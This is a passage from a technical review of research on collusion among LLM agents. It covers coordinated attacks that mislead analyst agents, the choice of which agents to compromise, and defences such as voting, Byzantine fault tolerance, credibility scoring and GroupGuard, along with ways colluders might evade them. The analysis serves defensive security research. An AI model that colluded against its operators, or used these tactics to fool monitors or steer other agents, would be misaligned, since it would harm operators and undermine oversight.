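This is possible because the coalition selects which facts to report. Suppose the odds that the airline is failing are 1 to 8, and each of three reports is twice as likely if it is failing as if it is not. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, to even. But a coalition that searched through hundreds of facts for three that sound ominous could have found them for a healthy airline too. The reports should then hardly move the odds, and the orchestrator is wrong to treat them as if they had arrived by chance.

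Hu and colleagues tested the idea on rumours from six real news events. A team of three attacking agents chose and arranged true social media posts to suggest a false story, and accounts under the attacker's control published them. Language models acting as neutral analysts then read the feed and answered questions about the event. On average, the eight proprietary models adopted the false story in 74.4% of cases and the six open models in 70.6%. These models are all now dated, and the rate varied widely among the proprietary ones, from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku.

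Passing the analysts' conclusions to a majority vote or to another model acting as judge did not help much. Both methods accepted the false story more than half the time.

In the experiment, the three agents that prepare the posts coordinate towards a common goal, so they collude against the analysts' operator, although they are outside the analysts' system. The accounts that publish the posts form a Sybil attack, since each one only posts what it receives. Hu and colleagues call the deceived analysts "implicit colluders" because they spread the false story, but the analysts are sincere and do not coordinate. Their agreement is a correlated failure with a shared source, which an attacker prepared.

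For one of the six events, Hu and colleagues also replaced the attacking team with a single model. The ASR fell from 77.0% to 26.8%, which they take as evidence that the attack depends on collaboration between specialists. Part of that drop may come from losing the team's rounds of criticism and revision, since the ASR fell to 63.5% when they removed only those rounds and kept the team. The comparison measures how well attackers prepare material outside the target system, not what several colluding agents inside it could add.

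### Telling coordination from a common cause

Suppose that the flight agent and the hotel agent both recommend the reseller's package in the same 10% of requests. If they acted independently, they would both recommend it in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of requests, so something must link them. They could both be reading a travel page that shows false prices one time in ten, or they could be colluding on only one request in ten to avoid attention. Even a very long log is not enough to tell these explanations apart if it contains only the recommendations.

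More information about the source helps. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two agents' recommendations and z the content of the shared page. If the page is the only link between them, then

P(a₁, a₂ | z) = P(a₁ | z) × P(a₂ | z).

If the page is the only link between two agents, their recommendations should be statistically independent among requests where the page was the same. Any remaining association shows another link, but that could be a second common cause, such as the same underlying model. A plan made beforehand is also a common cause, and a statistical test alone cannot distinguish it from an innocent one.

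Reading the agents' messages may not settle the question either. In one set of experiments that Rose and colleagues examined, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Messages can also overstate collusion. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that planned to collude in conversation but then often chose cooperative actions, a pattern they call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would report a successful coalition when there was at most an attempt.

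A tester can learn more by changing something and running the task again. The table shows what each explanation predicts when two agents push the same bad package. These predictions come from the definitions, not from experiments.

| Explanation | Block messages between the two agents | Replace the source they share | Make one agent honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination during the task | Their claims stop fitting together | Little change | The other agent adapts |
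| Plan made beforehand | Little change at first | Little change | The other may take over its part |
| Shared poisoned source | Little change | The behaviour stops | The other agent carries on |
| Independent compromises | Little change | Little change | The other agent carries on |
| Injection spreading, or copying | Stops if the block comes early enough | Little change | Matters only if the honest agent is the one that influenced the other |

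Making one agent honest is probably the most informative change, because it tests whether the agents share an objective. If its former partner takes over its part, that partner is working towards a result, but a partner that keeps repeating its own claim may only be passing on bad information. The test can miss colluding agents that follow a fixed script. It also needs many runs, since a language model may give different answers to the same request.

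In Colosseum, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents with ordinary instructions a private channel and compared them with a control in which every agent used one public channel. Coalition advantage increased in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence by itself, because about half the models would show an increase by chance if the channel had no effect. A separate model rated how collusive the conversations were from 0 to 5, and the rating rose by at least one point in only two of the 19 models. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward, advantage increased in 15 models and the rating rose by at least one point in 15.

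Even a clear increase would have two explanations. A private channel lets agents hide what they say, but it also lets them say more, and two agents that talk more may do their own tasks better. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these effects. A second public channel with the same capacity would be a better control, because it would add communication without secrecy.

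For many multi-agent attacks, removing the other agents shows whether the group caused the harm. If an injection does as much harm to one agent alone as to a group, the group was not the cause. This test doesn't work for collusion, which requires more than one agent, so Yang and colleagues argue that the comparison has to preserve the relation between agents. A matched comparison, such as three compromised agents that can coordinate against three that cannot, comes closest if both groups have the same harmful goal.

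An operator investigating a live incident can rarely run any of these tests. Rose and colleagues first define collusion causally, requiring that the harmful action would not have happened without the communication. They then drop this condition because a monitor cannot always replay events with one message missing. Their working definition requires only that the agents communicated and that harmful actions accompanied the communication. This definition is easier to apply, but it will count some groups as coalitions when their harmful actions had a common cause other than the communication.

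### Whether a security definition needs intent

There are strong reasons not to require intent. Foxabbott and colleagues leave it out because the harm is the same without it and because they do not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions. Rose and colleagues object that even this definition brings intent back, since it relies on each agent having known preferences, and it is unclear whether language models have coherent ones. They instead let the operator or another outside party decide which actions are harmful. A definition without intent also suits defenders, who can observe what agents do and may have to stop them before anyone understands why they did it.

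A definition based only on joint harm treats very different agents alike. It could count the deceived analysts in *Lying with Truths* as part of the coalition, or agents that unknowingly carry pieces of a backdoor. An operator who removed them would lose honest agents, and their replacements would read the same posts or call the same tools. Intent also helps predict what agents will do next, because agents that pursue a result will look for a way around a new obstacle, while agents that rely on the same bad source will stop when someone corrects it.

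However, the second argument mostly needs an objective in the behavioural sense, and a tester can look for that without settling whether a model has intentions. How much a shared objective matters depends on the decision. An operator deciding whether two matching reports deserve extra confidence needs to know only whether the reports are independent. An operator choosing between removing the agents and replacing their source also needs to know whether the agents share an objective.

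## Experiments with several coordinated agents

Few experiments compare coordinated attackers with the same number of attackers acting separately, a comparison needed to show what coordination adds. Several experiments meant to study collusion mainly measure other factors, such as which agents the attacker controls or how many of them repeat a claim.

### Two coordinated attackers against two separate ones

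The GroupGuard experiments come closest to a matched comparison. Tao and colleagues had five agents, two of them attackers, discuss each question for up to three rounds in a fully connected group. They used three open models and drew 100 questions from each of five public datasets: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K, MultiArith and SVAMP (mathematical word problems), and HumanEval (programming). The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of questions on which the attackers misled the group into a wrong answer.

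In two of the attacks, the attackers act separately. In one, each attacker confidently states false facts, and in the other, a planted prompt gives each attacker a disruptive personality. The other three attacks are GroupGuard's coordinated strategies: false consensus (the attackers endorse each other), targeted suppression (they discredit one agent) and group exclusion (they reject all outsiders). The table gives the average ASR over the five datasets.

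| Attack | Two attackers acting | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Separately | 31.6% | 32.4% | 47.4% |
| Disruptive personality | Separately | 28.0% | 32.8% | 26.8% |
| False consensus | Together | 46.4% | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| Targeted suppression | Together | 42.8% | 50.6% | 47.8% |
| Group exclusion | Together | 43.8% | 43.8% | 54.4% |

The best coordinated attack scores about 15 percentage points higher than the best separate one on DeepSeek-V3.1, 19 higher on Qwen3-32B and 7 higher on Qwen3-235B.

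Some individual results differ from the averages. On GSM8K with Qwen3-235B, separate misinformation succeeded on 53% of questions, ahead of false consensus (46%) and targeted suppression (49%). Only group exclusion did better, by one question in 100. On MMLU, separate misinformation beat both targeted suppression and group exclusion on two of the three models. Still, for every combination of model and dataset, at least one coordinated attack beat both separate ones. But there were three coordinated attacks and only two separate ones, so the coordinated side had more chances to produce the top score.

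Both conditions use the same number of attackers but give them different instructions. The coordinated attackers receive the same wrong answer to promote, their partner's identity and a set of social tactics. The separate attackers each invent their own false facts, so they may argue for different wrong answers. Some of the gain could therefore come from the shared target or from better instructions. A tighter control would give both pairs the same wrong answer and the same tactics, and tell the attackers in only one pair about their partner.

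The reported figures for DeepSeek-V3.1 are also inconsistent. In the fully connected group, the three coordinated attacks succeed in 43–46% of cases in the main results, but in 54–57% in an appendix that covers several topologies. For targeted suppression the gap is 14 points, about as large as the whole effect of coordination on that model.

The discrepancy also changes the conclusion about topology. Coordinated attacks succeeded 44–48% of the time in star, layered and mesh arrangements. A fully connected group is clearly more vulnerable than these according to the appendix, but topology makes almost no difference according to the main results. Tao and colleagues compared coordinated with separate attackers only in the fully connected group, so the gain from coordination in a star or layered system is unknown.

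Instructions to collude probably make two attackers more effective in a small discussion group. The 7–19 points are best read as the combined effect of coordination and different instructions.

### Which agents the attacker compromises

In many systems, some agents matter much more to safety than others. A bank's assistant might have one agent that checks the customer's identity, another that checks the device and a third that resets the password. An attacker who can compromise only two agents has to choose them well.

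*MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making this choice and tests it on simulated systems for banking, software engineering and customer relations. Each system is a tree, with an orchestrator at the top, group coordinators below it and specialist agents at the bottom. The attacker knows the agents' roles and how they are connected, and can read the messages between them. It can compromise a limited number of agents, but never the one that holds the target tool, such as a password-reset tool. The attack succeeds if the system uses that tool for the malicious purpose.

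The method ranks agents by their Shapley value, a concept from game theory that divides a joint result fairly among the members of a group. Let v(C) be the ASR when the agents in coalition C are compromised, and n the number of agents that the attacker could compromise. The Shapley value of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(C with i added) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition C that does not contain i. In words, imagine that the attacker compromises all the agents one by one in a random order. The Shapley value is the average rise in the ASR when agent i's turn comes.

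For example, suppose the travel assistant pays a refund only after an identity agent confirms who is asking and a price agent confirms the amount. A weather agent also sends a report, but refunds don't depend on it. The ASR is 10% if only the identity agent is compromised, 20% if only the price agent is, and 80% if both are. Compromising the weather agent never changes the ASR. The table shows how much each agent adds to the ASR in each of the six orders in which the three can be compromised.

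| Order of compromise | Identity agent adds | Price agent adds | Weather agent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, price, weather | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| Identity, weather, price | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| Weather, identity, price | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| Price, identity, weather | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Price, weather, identity | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Weather, price, identity | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **35** | **45** | **0** |

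The three values add up to 80, the ASR when all three agents are compromised. A high value means that the system's safety depends heavily on that agent not being compromised.

A ranking of single agents is not enough to choose a pair, so Xu and colleagues also calculate an interaction index. The index is the effect of compromising two agents together minus the sum of their separate effects, averaged over the possible states of the remaining agents. For the identity and price agents, it is 80 − 10 − 20 = 50. The index can also be negative. If compromising either of two agents alone gives an ASR of 50%, and compromising both still gives 50%, the index is 50 − 50 − 50 = −50. In one software engineering task that involved leaking personal data, the data engineer and the reliability engineer both had high Shapley values but interacted only weakly.

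Most agents had values near zero, and which agents were important depended on the task. An agent that retrieves transactions was critical in payment tasks but mattered little in others. The bank system has only six agents that an attacker could compromise, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible coalitions, so Xu and colleagues could calculate its values from every coalition. They had to estimate the values for the two larger systems from a sample of coalitions.

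With two compromised agents, MASTRIKE succeeded in 55.6% of tasks on average with GPT-5.5, 51.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61.8% with Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused on the other two models. Four earlier methods, which generally choose targets from descriptions of the agents' roles, reached at most 3% on GPT-5.5, 19% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1% on Claude Opus 4.7.

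One of those four was GroupGuard's coordinated attack, adapted to the new systems. It succeeded in 2.8%, 14.0% and 0% of tasks on the three models. Telling two agents to collude evidently achieves little if the agents are poorly chosen or their messages do not suit their roles.

It is harder to say how much of MASTRIKE's advantage comes from the choice of targets, because the method also writes a role-specific manipulation for each compromised agent and makes these manipulations consistent with one another. It can also revise them twice after a failure, while three of the four earlier methods get only one attempt.

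The extra attempts probably explain little of the attack's advantage, at least in the bank. The published rates for Claude Opus 4.7 there imply 152 successes in 200 cases, and the attack averaged 1.48 runs per case, or 296 in total. If the 48 failures each used all three permitted runs, they took 144 runs, leaving 152 for the 152 successes, so every success would have come on the first attempt. This is only an inference, because the figures for the other method that retries do not fit together as neatly. The advantage could come from better targets or better text, since the comparison changes both at once. Testing a version that wrote equally good text for two agents chosen by role would separate these explanations.

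The interaction index mostly reflects how the system combines its checks, rather than how much the attackers coordinate. In the refund example, the ASR jumps to 80% because a refund needs two approvals. Two attackers unaware of each other would also get through if each approved everything. Xu and colleagues cannot rule out this explanation from their estimates of v(C), because they gave the compromised agents coordinated replies in every coalition and so have no uncoordinated coalition for comparison.

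In one example attack, the agents handled a request to refund $192,000 to a customer who had paid $153,600. One compromised agent reported that the refund was eligible, and another reported that it was within the limits. Four honest agents then did their jobs, and the refund was paid. Each compromised agent could have given its answer without knowing anything about the other.

Varying the number of compromised agents gives better evidence that coordination helps the attacker. With the earlier methods, the ASR sometimes fell as the attacker compromised more agents, while with MASTRIKE it rose steadily. Xu and colleagues attribute the falls to compromised agents that contradicted one another and alerted the rest of the system. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. It would mean that coordination helps partly by keeping additional compromised agents from interfering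 with one another.

The results also varied by system. With Claude Opus 4.7, attacks succeeded in 60–95% of tasks in the banking system, depending on the type of attack, but in only 25–35% in the customer relations system. The lower success rates are weak evidence of safety, because with the same model the customer relations system completed none of the legitimate tasks involving deals and 5% of those involving payments.

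### Attacks that need both agents, and a lone insider

TAMAS, a benchmark by Kavathekar and colleagues, uses a stricter criterion for collusion. It counts an attack as successful only if both colluding agents call the harmful tools that the attacker gave them. Kavathekar and colleagues tested ten models, all now old, on 50 cases each, ten each from education, law, finance, healthcare and news.

By this criterion, collusion rarely worked. The text gives a success rate of 2–16%, although the detailed results for the AutoGen framework range from 0% to 34%. At least one of the two agents called its tool in 10–48% of cases. With GPT-4o and agents speaking in a fixed order, both agents called their tools in 6% of cases and at least one did in 48%. One agent is enough for many harmful actions, so the 6% figure alone could make the system seem safer than it was.

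Kavathekar and colleagues report that both Llama 3.1 8B agents acted in 34% of cases, but elsewhere they report that at least one agent called its tool in only 20%. The first figure cannot be higher than the second, so at least one of them is almost certainly wrong.

The two rates together allow a rough check for coordination. Suppose each agent calls its tool with probability p, regardless of what the other does. Then

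P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)² and P(both) = p².

With a fixed speaking order, and leaving out Llama 3.1 8B, at least one agent acted in 36% of cases on average. If the two agents acted independently and were equally willing to act, each would have acted with probability p = 0.2, and both would have acted in about 4% of cases. If one agent were more willing than the other, the expected figure would be lower. Both agents actually acted in about 11% of cases.

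The agents therefore acted together more often than independent agents would have. They may have encouraged each other, but some of the 50 cases may have been easier for both agents, which would produce the same pattern without coordination. To distinguish these explanations, a tester could run the same cases with two agents that have the same harmful instructions but do not know about each other.

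TAMAS also includes an attack in which a single compromised agent gives false or useless output. This attack succeeded in 20–70% of cases in the same AutoGen systems. A misleading output or a failed task counts as success here, and an agent can cause either just by doing its job badly, so the result does not show that one attacker is more dangerous than two.

Disrupting a group is easier than steering it. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an insider can disrupt one. The threat model allows several malicious insiders who coordinate, but the experiment has only one. Three honest agents, all running on GPT-4o, start at random points on a line numbered from 0 to 20 and try to meet within ten rounds. Each is stubborn, suggestible or neutral. A fourth agent tries to keep them apart while appearing to take part normally.

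The honest agents agreed in 95% of runs when the fourth agent was also honest. Agreement fell to 86% when the fourth agent was an insider prompted to prevent it, and to 83% when Sun and colleagues had trained the insider by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They conclude that training makes the insider stronger, but present the results as preliminary.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Across the ten possible mixes of personalities, the trained insider did more damage than the prompted one in five and less in the other five. In one mix, two stubborn agents and a neutral one, the rate of agreement rose from 82% without an insider to 92% with the prompted insider and 96% with the trained one. Each mix had only 50 runs, so chance could explain much of this.

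The study is still a useful baseline for tests with several insiders. A single insider prevented agreement in roughly a tenth of the runs that would otherwise have reached it.

### Measuring collusion by lost reward

Colluding agents may also take a little more than their share while everyone's work still gets done. Nakamura and colleagues' Colosseum tasks can reveal this because the joint reward can be split into each agent's contribution.

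In the hospital task, agents that run departments schedule patients, and a provisioner agent distributes supplies. A patient who completes treatment earns the group 1,000 points, minus one for each hour the treatment takes. The group loses 500 points for each step the agents fail to schedule and 300 for each step they schedule without enough supplies. In the software task, each agent claims at most one ticket. The score rises with the number and priority of the tickets claimed and falls when a ticket doesn't suit the agent's skills or when two agents claim the same one. In a third task, agents schedule meetings so that as many participants as possible can attend.

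Nakamura and colleagues use two measures of regret, the reward that agents could have had but did not get. Overall regret compares the group's total reward with the best possible total, on a scale where 0 is best. An agent's own regret is the extra reward it could have earned if it alone had changed its choice. If the colluders' average regret is 2 points and the other agents' is 10, the coalition has an advantage of 8 points.

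Each hospital coalition had one of three aims: to enrich itself without reducing the total, to enrich itself whatever happened to the total, or to reduce the total even at its own expense. When the coalition included the provisioner, both kinds of self-enrichment left overall regret at 0.04–0.09, the same as with honest agents, while the colluders' own regret was only 0.02–0.08. Deliberate sabotage raised overall regret to 0.16–0.30. Coalitions made up only of departments were less effective, with regret of 0.20–0.32 for their own members when they tried to enrich themselves without reducing the total.

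An operator who watched only the hospital's total reward would therefore miss a coalition that included the provisioner and aimed to increase its own reward. As with MASTRIKE, the result shows the value of controlling a particular agent. The comparison is between two kinds of coalition, so it doesn't show how much the provisioner could have achieved alone.

The meeting task comes closer to isolating how attackers organise themselves. Adversaries running on GPT-4.1-mini spread false claims about other participants, for example that someone would be travelling all week. In one version, all the adversaries repeated the same claim about one victim, while in the other each chose a different victim.

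When the adversaries shared a victim, belief in the claim grew roughly in proportion to their number, but the joint reward was less sensitive to that number. When they had different victims, the claims convinced fewer agents but lowered the joint reward further, so spreading several lies disrupted the schedule more than repeating one. Both versions involve coordination, because adversaries who each take a different victim have also divided up the work. The experiment therefore does not show what attackers could do without a plan.

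Coordination can also fail. In the software task, Nakamura and colleagues told colluders to influence the other agents by claiming authority or trading favours. In the worst cases, this multiplied the colluders' own regret by 2.65 and 2.77, because they chose the same attractive ticket and were penalised for the duplicate claim. Presenting a poor choice to others as a helpful suggestion worked more consistently. In a separate test with six agents, two of them colluders, a simple instruction to maximise their combined reward gave the coalition a larger advantage than instructions that encouraged deception and manipulation.

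These experiments are small, and most use five random starting conditions per setting and the same model for every agent. Each agent also decides in a single stage after the discussion. A coalition that could take turns, repay favours or recover from a clash over a ticket might do better.

### Pressure from peers

Colluding attackers need honest agents to go along with them, so it matters how readily an agent follows its peers. Two tests have measured this directly. In AE Studio's 181 trials with a forum of 24 agents, 15% leaked a piece of confidential data and 24% ran a script, compared with 2% and 0% in the control.

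These large differences suggest that peers can draw an agent into actions it would otherwise almost never take. They would show that coordination had an effect only if the control contained equally hostile peers that acted separately.

Check Point, a security vendor with a commercial interest in such findings, tested an agent with scripted teammates. The violation rate rose from 44% to 98% as the teammates reversed their position, but direct argument lowered it. Scripted teammates cannot adapt to the target or to one another, so the test measures only how an agent responds to apparent agreement. A real coalition would also have to produce that agreement and maintain it when challenged.

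The effect of direct argument fits with a minor result from TAMAS. Kavathekar and colleagues had one compromised agent use only persuasive language, and the attack failed with every model and in every configuration. Tests with a single agent arguing for a harmful action may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when several agents appear to have already accepted it. The false consensus attack in GroupGuard relies on this kind of apparent agreement, and it had the highest average ASR on two of the three models.

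## Defences that assume independent agents

An operator who does not trust one agent's answer can put the same question to several agents and act only if enough of them agree. The case for doing this has three premises:

- Each agent is usually right.
- The agents' mistakes are independent, so an error by one does not make the same error more likely in another.
- Honest agents are not swayed, meaning that an agent with the right answer keeps it when others disagree.

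If these premises hold, agreement is good evidence that an answer is correct, because several agents would rarely make the same mistake by chance. Collusion undermines each premise. Members of a coalition are wrong on purpose and in the same way, and the GroupGuard attacks worked by persuading the group to abandon correct answers.

### What two colluders do to a vote

Suppose that five agents answer a question independently and each is right 80% of the time. The chance that at least three are right is

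10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%.

If two of the five agents always back the same wrong answer, the majority is correct only if all three honest agents are right. That happens 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time, whereas a single honest agent is right 80% of the time.

The fall to 51% comes from having two agents that are always wrong, whether or not they collude. Collusion matters under a looser rule, in which the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority. The table is for a question with many possible answers, such as a price, on the assumption that only colluders ever give the same wrong answer.

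| The five agents | Right answer gets at least three votes | Right answer gets more votes than any other |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest | 94% | 99% |
| Three honest, two attackers with different wrong answers | 51% | 90% |
| Three honest, two colluders with the same wrong answer | 51% | 51% |

Two honest agents can outvote two attackers who give different wrong answers, but they only tie with two who collude on the same one. On a yes-or-no question, coordination doesn't help attackers in the vote itself, because there is only one wrong answer.

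Mistakes can also coincide without an attacker. Suppose that on 10% of questions a flaw in a shared model makes all five agents wrong together, and that on the rest each agent is independently right eight times in nine. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, but the chance of a correct majority falls from 94% to 89%. Adding agents could bring that chance close to 100% if their mistakes were independent, but with the shared flaw it can't exceed 90%.

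### Byzantine fault tolerance

Distributed computing has dealt with a related problem since the early 1980s. A bank may keep its records on several machines in case some fail, but the machines must agree on what the records are. A machine is Byzantine if it may do anything, including staying silent or sending different machines conflicting messages. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree whether to attack a city or retreat, although some of them are traitors.

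A protocol tolerates f faulty members out of n if the honest members always reach the same decision, and if they decide on x whenever all of them started with x. The classical bound is

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Counting replies is one way to derive this bound. Up to f members may never answer, so a member cannot wait for more than n − f replies before it decides. Any two sets of n − f members share at least n − 2f members. At least one shared member must be honest to prevent the two sets from confirming conflicting decisions. Since f of the shared members could be faulty, n − 2f must be at least f + 1, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

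A group of seven members can tolerate two faulty ones, but tolerating three would take ten members. With two faulty members among seven, a decision needs five replies. Any two sets of five share at least three members, at least one of whom is honest. With three faulty members, a decision can wait for only four replies, and two sets of four may share only one member. If that member is faulty, it can confirm a payment to one set and a refusal to the other. Yang and colleagues use the case of three malicious agents among seven to show where the guarantee stops applying.

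Even within the bound, the protocol guarantees only that honest agents agree, not that they are right. If every honest agent reads the same false hotel listing, they can all adopt the false price without breaking the protocol. Honest language-model agents also make their own mistakes. In a group of seven agents where two are always wrong and five are each right 80% of the time, the bound holds, but a correct majority needs at least four of the five honest agents to be right. That happens 74% of the time, which is less often than a single honest agent is right.

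The theory's assumptions about faults also fit language-model agents poorly. The designer sets f in advance, which is reasonable if faults are rare and independent. But if all seven agents use the same model and read the same page, an injection that works on one will probably work on the others, and the number of faulty agents can go from zero to seven at once.

A language-model agent may also change its answer because another agent sounds convincing, whereas an honest member in the theory follows the protocol whatever it hears. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, measured this effect on 50 programming problems with Llama 3.2, a small and now old model. Accuracy was 32% before the agents exchanged messages, and afterwards an honest agent's final answers were right only 16% of the time.

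Membership may not be fixed either. Yang and colleagues argue that a claim to tolerate some fraction of malicious agents is incomplete unless the system controls who counts as a member. Suppose one of two faulty agents in a group of seven can create a helper with its own vote. Three of the eight members are now faulty, and the guarantee no longer holds even though the attacker has compromised no other existing agent.

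### Choosing the most typical answer

Some defences replace the simple vote with a rule that weighs answers. CP-WBFT, which adapts Byzantine fault tolerance to language models, scores each response for confidence and selects the highest-scoring one. The score comes either from the agent itself or from a separate trained model. Self-reported confidence is easy to exploit, since a malicious agent can claim to be certain.

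Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, attacked this rule and several others. Each system had four groups of ten agents, one group per role, and the attacker controlled two agents in one group. Against the existing rules, their attack succeeded in up to 100% of tasks. One of those rules has several models score every response and combines the scores to limit the effect of outliers. It still failed in 44–54% of tasks when the attacker had no inside knowledge.

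The SecMAS rule picks the response that most resembles the others. It uses an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists. In a group of m agents with at most f malicious, it adds up each response's similarity to its m − f − 2 closest neighbours and selects the response with the highest total. With ten agents and f = 2, each response is compared with its six closest neighbours. A colluder has only one accomplice, so at least five of those six are honest responses, which its own response has to resemble to score highly.

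SecMAS kept the attack success rate close to zero, even when the attackers knew the rule and had read the honest agents' responses. This is the best evidence that cross-checking can withstand a coalition, but the experiment met the defence's assumptions unusually well. Without an attack, the system solved every task. The agents within a group answered separately, so nobody could sway them, and they ran on a mixture of six models. The coalition never had more than the two members that the rule allows for. The setup also requires ten agents for each role.

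Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for m > 2f + 1, but it is much weaker than the measured results. Suppose every honest response has a similarity above 0.95 to the correct one, where the maximum is 1. With ten agents and f = 2, the theorem guarantees only that the selected response has a similarity above about 0.49.

A dangerous response can also closely resemble a correct one. In the targeted attacks, the attacker's chosen answer differed substantially from the truth, so the results do not cover a response that copies the honest answer but changes one digit of a bank account number. That change might barely affect the response's embedding.

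The rule removes no agents, so it has no false alarms in the usual sense, but it can reject an honest agent's report that is correct and unusual. Brito and Baquero (2026) point out in *When Latent Agents Lie* that an honest specialist may stand out because it has seen information that the others lack. In the travel assistant, the flight and hotel agents do different jobs, so their reports should not resemble each other.

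### Scoring agents by their record

Ebrahimi and colleagues weight agents by past performance. Each agent starts with a credibility of, say, 0.5. After each question, the team receives a reward r between −1 and 1 for the quality of its answer, and each agent receives a contribution score c for its influence on that answer. The system then sets

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η·c·r),

where η controls how fast the scores change. If η is 0.2, an agent that contributed 0.5 to a completely wrong answer falls from 0.5 to 0.45. After ten such answers it is at about 0.17. A coordinator model sees the scores and gives more weight to credible agents.

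When agents talk to one another, a judge model reads the final answer, the individual answers and the message log to decide what each agent contributed. The operator must therefore trust both the judge and the coordinator. Replacing the judge, GPT-4o mini, with a much weaker model cut one team's accuracy on mathematical word problems by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a strong judge is available, it might be simpler to have the judge do the task itself.

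In the main experiments, three of five agents were adversaries that inserted subtle errors. Credibility scores usually helped, for example by raising a Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on word problems from 65% to 75.5%. The paper describes gains for every model and benchmark, but its detailed results include one loss of 7 percentage points.

Plain majority voting did better than credibility scores on those word problems, which is surprising because most of the voters were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that some adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion, either to avoid exposure or because honest agents had persuaded them. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how a defence would perform against a determined coalition.

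The equivalent of a false alarm here is an honest agent losing influence it should have kept. Errors by the judge sometimes caused this on mathematical problems, when the coordinator favoured an adversary's answer. The paper does not report how often this happened.

Colluding agents could also praise each other's work in the message log to persuade the judge to give them more credit for each success. Or they could answer honestly for a long time to build credibility, then use it to outweigh the honest agents on one valuable question. If two colluders have scores of 0.9 and three honest agents have scores of 0.5, the colluders' combined weight is 1.8 against 1.5. Ebrahimi and colleagues hide the scores from the agents to prevent gaming, but their adversaries followed fixed instructions, and they concede that more sophisticated ones might evade the scheme.

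### GroupGuard's three layers

A record of past answers is of little use against agents that have just begun to collude. GroupGuard, which Tao and colleagues built to defend against collusive attacks they had designed, instead examines how agents interact during a discussion.

The monitoring layer is an auditor model that reads the whole conversation and labels each message as support, questioning or information. From these labels it draws a graph of who supports and who challenges whom. For false consensus, the suspicion score of a group C is

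S(C) = ½ × loyalty + ½ × aggression.

Loyalty is the average strength of support between members, and aggression is the average strength of their challenges to outsiders. If two of five agents support each other at full strength (1) and both challenge one of the three outsiders at full strength, their loyalty is 1. Their aggression is 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33, because two members and three outsiders make six possible challenges. The score is about 0.67. For group exclusion, the auditor replaces aggression with the share of outsiders that the group has challenged.

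Agents with high scores go to the probing layer, which asks them multiple-choice questions about workplace situations. In one, a colleague criticises the agent's plan, and the options range from thanking the colleague to organising others against them. Tao and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew which agents were malicious, and kept the questions that best distinguished those agents from the rest. The removal layer then permanently cuts all outgoing connections from any agent that fails, so it can no longer send messages to the group.

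Average detection accuracy was 71–88%, depending on the model and the attack. Adding the probing questions to monitoring improved accuracy considerably, for example from 63% to 83% on DeepSeek-V3.1 with false consensus. GroupGuard's average accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of that of G-Safeguard, an earlier graph-based detector, so its main advantage is that it needs no training data.

GroupGuard's rule for detecting targeted suppression does not fit the experiment well. It counts an agent as a victim only if the attacks on it exceed the group average by a set number of standard deviations, two by default. In a group of five, no value can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold of three or four could never be met. Tao and colleagues nevertheless report about 84–85% accuracy at both thresholds. The rule also requires most attacks to come from a few sources,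 with an entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread) below 0.6. Two agents who attack equally often have an entropy of 0.69, so the rule would miss them. Either other parts of GroupGuard caught these attackers, or the software differs from the published description.

The three accuracy figures for 20 agents with GroupGuard (83.2%, 85.4% and 88.0%) are identical to the detection rates for five agents on DeepSeek-V3.1. This may be a copying error, so the claim that the defence scales to larger groups needs checking.

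False alarms matter more when a defence removes agents than when it weights their answers, because removal is permanent. Between 71% and 90% of the agents that GroupGuard flagged were attackers, depending on the attack and dataset. For false consensus on the GSM8K word problems, it caught 89.7% of attackers, and 80.2% of flagged agents were attackers. With two attackers and three honest agents in each discussion, it therefore flagged about 15% of honest agents. Removing one honest agent leaves two facing any colluders that escaped detection.

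These rates come from discussions that all contained attackers. If the 15% false-positive rate also applied to ordinary discussions and mistakes were independent, GroupGuard would remove at least one honest agent from about 55% of five-agent groups. If only one discussion in 100 contained a coalition, about 98% of the agents it flagged would be honest. The false-positive rate in ordinary discussions may well be lower, since colluders probably provoke some of the hostility that makes honest agents look suspicious. An operator would need to measure it before allowing automatic removal.

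Tao and colleagues leave disguised attackers to future work. An attacker that knew the method could spread its support across the group, avoid obvious hostility and choose the polite answer to every probing question.

### Detecting collusion from internal activity

Colluding agents can control what they write, but may have less control over the computation that produces it. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (September 2026) describes how Rose and colleagues use this idea to detect collusion from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe (a simple classifier) learns which activation patterns accompany collusion. The method then combines the signals from all agents, for instance by checking whether a few stand out from the rest.

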